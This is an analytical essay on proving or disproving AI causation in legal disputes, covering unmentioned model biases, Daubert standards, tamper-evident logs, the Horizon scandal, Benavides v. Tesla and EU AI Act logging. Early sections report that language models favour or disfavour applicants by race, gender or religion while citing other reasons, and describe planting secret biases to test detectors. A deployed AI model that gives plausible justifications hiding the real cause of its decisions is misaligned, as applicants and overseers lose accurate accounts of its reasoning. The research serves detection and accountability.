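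Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to solve a hard problem. A CV offers many good reasons for or against a candidate, so a model can easily produce a plausible justification that leaves out the real cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty.

### An automated search for unmentioned biases

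Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search and applied it to the same CVs and to invented loan and university applications. One language model generates a list of factors that might matter. Another writes paired versions of each application that differ in one factor, and the system checks whether the target model's decisions change. It reports a bias if the factor shifts decisions significantly but the target model cites that factor in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

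In hiring, the system found unmentioned gender bias in five of seven models and unmentioned racial bias in five. These biases again favoured women and Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 points. The system also found that one model preferred Spanish speakers although the job description did not mention languages, a bias nobody had specified in advance. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, and in the rest it interpreted the same debts differently.

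Unlike most work on interpretability, the study measured how often its system detected a bias. The researchers instructed a model to apply a secret bias in each of 40 tests, and the system found the bias in 34 (85%). With so few tests, the true rate could be from about 70% to 94%. It may also be lower for natural biases, which can be weaker than deliberate ones. The system also can't find a factor that nobody suggests.

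The system also compares how many decisions change in each direction, so it misses effects that cancel out, just as a comparison of selection rates does.

The direction of bias can differ in other settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested models in a Japanese context, notes that studies disagree on whether models prefer men or women, perhaps because of the wording of job descriptions. A defendant should therefore test its own model with the prompts it used.

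### What a court could accept

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence partly by asking whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it and how widely they accept it. A positive finding can meet these standards if the expert confirms it by intervening in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. A negative finding is harder to defend, because few methods have a known detection rate. For example, an expert could not correctly testify that a SHAP value of zero proves that race had no effect, because a published theorem shows that it does not.

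A defendant could measure the detection rate for its own case. An independent expert would make copies of the AI, plant an influence of race in some of them, and ask the defendant's expert to identify which ones. Finding 11 out of 11 planted influences would show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the detection rate is above 75%. Showing that it is above 90% would take 29 out of 29. The copies without a planted influence would show the false alarm rate. The planted influences should be as weak as the one the claimant alleges, and should not leave traces like those Xu and Gao found in tests of failure attribution.

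Courts also have reason to insist on independent testing. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research that found vendors of hiring tools often could not support their claims to have reduced bias. But only someone with access to a model's weights can examine its activations. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually has no such access, and neither does the applicant, so either would need the maker's cooperation or a court order.

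### When the search finds nothing

The measured detection rates give very different results when an expert finds no sign of influence:

| Where the expert looked | Detection rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about CVs | 5% at most | 49% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, planted hints | 25% | 43% | 75% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash's reasoning, planted hints | 39.7% | 38% | 71% |
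| Automated search, planted biases | 85% | 13% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's reasoning, planted hints | 89.9% | 9% | 29% |

The figures don't account for false alarms, and they hold only if each method works as well on the disputed decision as it did in the experiment. That is doubtful for the planted-hint experiment, because its multiple-choice questions differ greatly from hiring decisions.

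An applicant who has the burden of proof needs a positive finding, such as evidence that editing the model to remove race from its calculations changes its recommendation from rejection to an interview. The applicant must also show that the edit's side effects don't explain the change and, as with a replay, that the recruiter would have followed the new recommendation.

If the company has the burden of proof and other evidence puts the probability that race influenced the decision at 80%, model reasoning that doesn't mention race will almost never be enough. An automated search that detects such influence 85% of the time and finds none could satisfy the ordinary civil standard, but not a court that has to be almost sure.

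The experiments behind the table counted influences that changed answers or decisions, so they don't show how often the methods would detect race if it contributed to a rejection that would have happened anyway. This is a further difficulty for the company under NESS and similar tests. To measure the detection rate, an expert would have to plant a racial bias in a model, give the model applications it would also reject for other reasons, and check whether the methods still found the bias.

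## Logs and records

The simplest evidence that an AI system did not cause a harmful outcome is a trustworthy record that it produced no output in the case, that nobody opened the output, or that the output arrived after the decision. If the record shows that the model never ran, there is no need to examine it for bias.

Suppose a radiologist signs a report of "no tumour" at 14:05, and the hospital's AI marks the same scan as clear at 14:20. The AI's answer cannot have contributed to a report that already existed. This order of events defeats a claim under both the but-for test and the broader tests of causation.

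The record has to cover every way the AI could have affected the patient. Suppose the logs show that the AI gave its answer on a scan 15 minutes after the radiologist read it. The AI might still have moved the scan down the radiologist's list that morning, which would have affected when it was read. A second doctor might have looked at the scan later and been reassured by the AI's answer. If the hospital bought the AI to answer within five minutes, the delay may itself be the defect. The two times may also come from different computers. If their clocks can differ by 20 minutes, a 15-minute gap does not show which event came first.

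Showing that a radiologist never learned of an AI system's result is harder than showing that the system never produced one. Many programs display part of a result before anyone opens it, for example as a red flag beside a patient's name. The radiologist can also hear the result from a colleague.

### What a log has to contain

Different entries in a log support different denials:

| What the log records | Claim it can support |
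|---|---|
| When the AI ran and when it produced each output | Nobody used the AI |
| When the software displayed the output, and who opened it | Nobody used the AI |
| The reviewer's own judgement before seeing the output | The AI made no difference |
| Model version, input, output and random seed | The AI made no difference (through a replay), or it worked properly |
| Who made the decision, when and for what stated reasons | A person bears the responsibility |
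| Every later edit, with its time and author | Any of these, because it shows whether the other entries are original |

The log has to contain a copy of the input the AI received. A link to a patient's file, for example, is not enough, because staff may have corrected the file since. If the AI has several components, the log also has to include the output of each one. *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, a presentation by Fernández-Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, gives the example of a street-cleaning robot that hits a colourful pushchair parked in front of an advertisement with similar colours. The robot may have misread the image, reacted too slowly, had a faulty sensor or come under attack. An expert who knows only that such collisions happen more often near colourful backgrounds needs logs and technical documentation to rule out the other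 explanations.

If a log has no entry for anyone opening the AI's output, the strength of that evidence depends on the log's detection rate, which is the share of openings it records. This rate is unusually easy to measure, because an engineer can open the output 300 times and count the entries. If the log records all 300, the detection rate is above 99% at the usual 95% confidence level, and an empty log lowers the probability that someone opened the output from, say, 80% to below 4%. With 30 successful tests, the detection rate could be as low as about 90%, and the probability could still be 27%. The log could also have failed on the day of the decision, which these tests would not detect, so the engineer should check that it recorded other people's activity at that hour.

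### Tamper-evidence

A company that controls its log can change it after a complaint. One protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and in a hash chain each code also depends on the one before it.

Suppose a recruiter rates an applicant at 62, sees the AI's score of 41 and changes the rating to 44. A toy version of the chain could multiply the previous code by 31, add the new number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder, starting from a code of 0. After a lawsuit begins, the employer changes the first rating to 44 to make it look as if the AI had no effect:

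| Entry | Number recorded | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's first rating | 62, changed to 44 | 62 | 44 |
| AI's score | 41 | 23 | 47 |
| Recruiter's final rating | 44 | 78 | 46 |

The change alters every later code. If the employer had sent the last code, 78, to an outside body on the day of the decision, an expert who recalculated the chain would get 46 and know that someone had altered the log. If nobody outside had a copy of the code, the employer could recalculate the whole chain and nobody would notice. A forger could easily find a different entry with the same code in this example, because there are only 97 possible codes. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with the functions that real systems use, such as SHA-256.

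A hash chain protects entries only after someone has made them. It does not show that the first rating was honest, that the clock was right or that the log covers everything that happened. If the recruiter saw the AI's score on a colleague's screen before entering the 62, the chain will be intact but the log will still be misleading. An employer could also keep two logs, lodge codes for both with the outside body and later produce the more convenient one, unless that body records how many logs exist.

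### The Post Office Horizon case

The best-known warning about computer records comes from Horizon, ordinary accounting software that the British Post Office introduced around 1999. The company now called Fujitsu built it. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to pay for most shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall they could not explain, the Post Office often demanded the money or prosecuted them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

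English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to Computer Weekly, a 1984 law required proof that a computer was operating properly, but the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended the presumption instead. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that in principle it takes little evidence to rebut the presumption, and the party relying on the computer must then prove that it was reliable.

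Subpostmasters could rarely produce even that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. In 2006 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. Castleton blamed Horizon but could not identify the error. He lost the case and had to pay about £321,000 in legal costs.

The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust" and that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely. More than 500 subpostmasters challenged this in a High Court group lawsuit, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled largely in their favour. He found that the first version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", that the second was somewhat better but still had many faults, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was reasonably robust.

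Two sets of Fujitsu records were central to this finding: files called PEAKs, which logged individual incidents, and a known error log, which described recurring faults. These records showed that staff had known for years about faults that could create false shortfalls. In one incident from 2015, a subpostmaster moved £8,000 to another branch, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false discrepancy of £24,000. *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020) reports that the Post Office withheld hundreds of thousands of these records until 2019 and did not disclose everything even then.

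The judge found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if someone at the branch had made it. Until July 2015, the log of staff with the most powerful access showed only when they logged on and off, so finding no altered transactions in it was not evidence that there were none. Fujitsu also put digital seals on its archived transaction data. Like a hash chain, the seals could show that nobody had changed an archived file, but not that the transactions in it were genuine.

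### Why general reliability does not clear a system in one case

Even if Horizon had been very reliable overall, this would not have shown that it was right about a particular shortfall. Suppose that software produces correct accounts 99.99% of the time, and each error creates a false shortfall. A million monthly accounts will then include 100 false shortfalls. If theft and careless counting cause another 100, the software is responsible for half of the shortfalls that investigators see.

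The Post Office's expert witness made a similar mistake by arguing that a fault was very unlikely to have affected any given claimant because there were so many branch accounts. Fraser rejected these calculations. They treated the claimants' branches as average, but people sued because they had shortfalls they could not explain.

Proof of a fault at one branch does not show that the same fault caused a shortfall at another. An expert needs the second branch's records, including the software version, any incident reports and all remote access during the month in question. Similarly, the maker of a hiring tool that scores 99.99% of applications correctly needs the log for the claimant's application to show that the tool scored that one correctly.

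It is unclear how much harm the presumption itself did. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, reports that, as far as its author knew, nobody had ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. It also notes the view that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof. According to Computer Weekly, the injustice was that subpostmasters had to say what was wrong with a system they had no access to. On that view, abolishing the presumption would not be enough unless courts also enforced disclosure of error logs.

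### Reform of the presumption in 2026

In May 2024 Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions that met certain conditions, but the presumption remains. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it in criminal cases (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). In September 2026 the government's website still listed this call for evidence as closed, with no outcome.

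Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment they debated in February would have made prosecutors show that their hardware and software were reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the one they debated on 10 March would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

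Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, withdrew it after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, understood that the minister preferred to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The bill became law in May without the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, did not discuss computer evidence at its next meeting, according to the minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026).

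The main argument for keeping the presumption is that almost all modern evidence comes from computers, so trials would slow down if someone had to prove that every phone and till was working. Arbuthnot replied, using comparisons from the minister's own letter, that criminal trials continue in France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, in Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and in India, which has a strict authentication procedure.

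Changing the criminal rules would do little for most people harmed by AI, because they would sue in the civil courts. Arbuthnot asked the minister to change the civil rules too. Baroness Kidron raised a problem that applies in both kinds of court: how someone can challenge a system without proper access to it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the plaintiffs recovered records that Tesla said it did not have. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. McGee dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring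 her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car's computer had collected video and sensor data from the moments before the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car sent this "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers shortly after the impact and then marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the data in a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, along with a record that Tesla had received it. Tesla then located its copy. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding or losing evidence, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

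The deleted file had left traces because deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The record of the upload mattered as much as the data because it showed where a second copy should be. A log of what a system sends and deletes can therefore help even when the main record is missing.

The data let the plaintiffs' experts reconstruct what the car had detected. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had failed to warn the driver and that Tesla should not have let it operate on that kind of road. Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The pedal record is good evidence that the software did not choose the speed, but it does not show whether McGee would have watched the road without Autopilot. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla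 to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer told the jury the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. Vehicle data can only partly show how much a driver relied on the software, which is the same question as how much a reviewer relied on a score.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault between two parties whom the jury considered causes of the harm, not the probability that Autopilot affected whether the harm occurred.

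Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt non-standard safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

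### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* were lucky that the car recorded so much. The EU's AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine.

Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

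Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a hiring tool, the Act does not expressly require a record of when the recruiter opened the score or what the recruiter thought beforehand. An employer could therefore comply with the Act and still be unable to show that the score did not affect the decision.

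The retention period may also be too short. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If a missed tumour is found after a year, a hospital that chose the six-month minimum may already have deleted the log. The patient could argue that six months was not a suitable period for a cancer-screening tool, but even a successful argument would not recover the log.

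In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that a private employer bought in 2026 might therefore never have to meet the logging rules.

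### What courts infer from missing records

English judges have long drawn conclusions from missing evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

How much a court should infer from a missing log depends on why it is missing. Suppose companies fail to produce a log in 60% of cases where it would show that the AI influenced the decision, but in only 20% of cases where it would not. A missing log then raises the probability of influence from 50% to 75%. If a company automatically deletes every log after six months, before anyone has complained, the deletion is equally likely in both kinds of case and the probability stays at 50%.

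American federal courts make a similar distinction. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair that harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if it intended to deprive the other side of the information. The rule does not cover a log that the company never created, because there was nothing to preserve.

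Under German medical law, courts presume that a doctor who fails to record an important, medically necessary measure did not take it. Under a comparable rule for AI, courts would presume that a reviewer who recorded no independent judgement did not make one. The reviewer's employer could still rebut the presumption with other evidence.

Records can also disappear by accident. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a fault in software used by the courts of England and Wales that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden from view. A court should therefore look for copies elsewhere before it infers anything from a missing record. Such a search can succeed decades later. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office had at first said it had no information about Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon,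 but campaigners pieced together how the program worked from material that individuals had kept.

### Selective logging and privacy

One objection to relying on logs is that companies will keep the ones that favour them. An employer might record every time a recruiter disagreed with the AI but not how long the recruiter looked at its score. It might also have several logs and produce only the one that helps its case most.

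Selective disclosure can be a serious problem even if every log is genuine. Suppose that an AI's influence has a 60% chance of leaving a trace in each of three logs, independently of the others, and that no log shows a false trace. An influenced decision will leave all three logs clean only 6% of the time (0.4³), but it will leave at least one clean 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and an employer that can choose which log to produce will choose that one. If influence was initially as likely as not, three clean logs lower its probability to 6%, but a single clean log that the employer selected lowers it only to 44%.

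Courts can limit a company's ability to produce only the logs that favor it by ordering it to list all its logs before it produces any, and legislators can specify what the logs must contain. It also helps that companies usually create logs to run and repair their systems, long before they know which entries will matter in court. The Horizon error records and Tesla's crash data both helped the people suing the company that held them.

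Privacy is a stronger reason to keep fewer records. A complete log from a hiring system contains applicants' CVs, and one from a hospital system contains medical images. Logs also show how quickly each member of staff works and how often they disagree with the software, and a manager could use this to punish disagreement. Keeping logs for ten years gives hackers more to steal. Under the GDPR, organisations may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, though they may retain data needed for legal claims.

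Organisations can reduce the privacy risk of keeping logs while preserving most of the evidence. They could delete the contents early but keep the times, the model version and a hash of the input. If a job applicant kept the original CV, an expert could later confirm that it matches the hash and run the AI on it again. The organisation needs to add a random number to the input before hashing it, because otherwise someone could work out a short input, such as a score from 0 to 100, by trying every possibility. This method fails if nobody has kept the original input. A hospital could instead encrypt the full log and give the key to an outside body that releases it only on a court's order.

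Logging may also change the behavior it records. A physician who knows that the software times each review may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Records of a first judgement are harder to fake, but a hurried physician could still enter "deny" every time and wait to see what the AI recommends.

### Logs under each burden of proof

A good log can settle a case under either burden, but an incomplete one usually hurts whichever side has to prove its claim:

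| What the records show | Claimant must prove causation | Defendant must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable log, and nobody saw the output before the decision | defendant wins | defendant wins |
| Reviewer recorded a refusal before opening the output | defendant probably wins | defendant probably wins |
| Reviewer opened the output first, and nothing else is known | defendant probably wins | claimant probably wins |
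| No log, because of routine deletion | defendant probably wins | claimant probably wins |
| No log, because the defendant destroyed it to hide evidence | claimant may win | claimant wins |

The first two rows assume that the AI had no earlier influence on which case the reviewer saw or when. In the third row, the log shows only that the reviewer could have followed the AI's advice. A claimant would need more, such as a replay with a different result and evidence that this reviewer usually accepts the AI's advice.

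If a court has to be almost sure that the AI made no difference, a log showing that nobody saw the output is one of the few kinds of evidence that could be enough. The defendant would still have to show that the log reliably records views. If other evidence puts the probability that someone saw the output at 80%, the log needs to record about 97% of views. About 110 successful tests in a row would establish that rate, and they would take about a morning to run if the version of the software that the reviewer used still exists.

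The defendant may not have the relevant log. The company that makes a hospital's AI can usually prove when its server sent an answer, but only the hospital can prove when the radiologist opened it. The company can protect itself by agreeing with the hospital, before any patient is harmed, on what the hospital will record, how long it will keep the records and when the company may see them.
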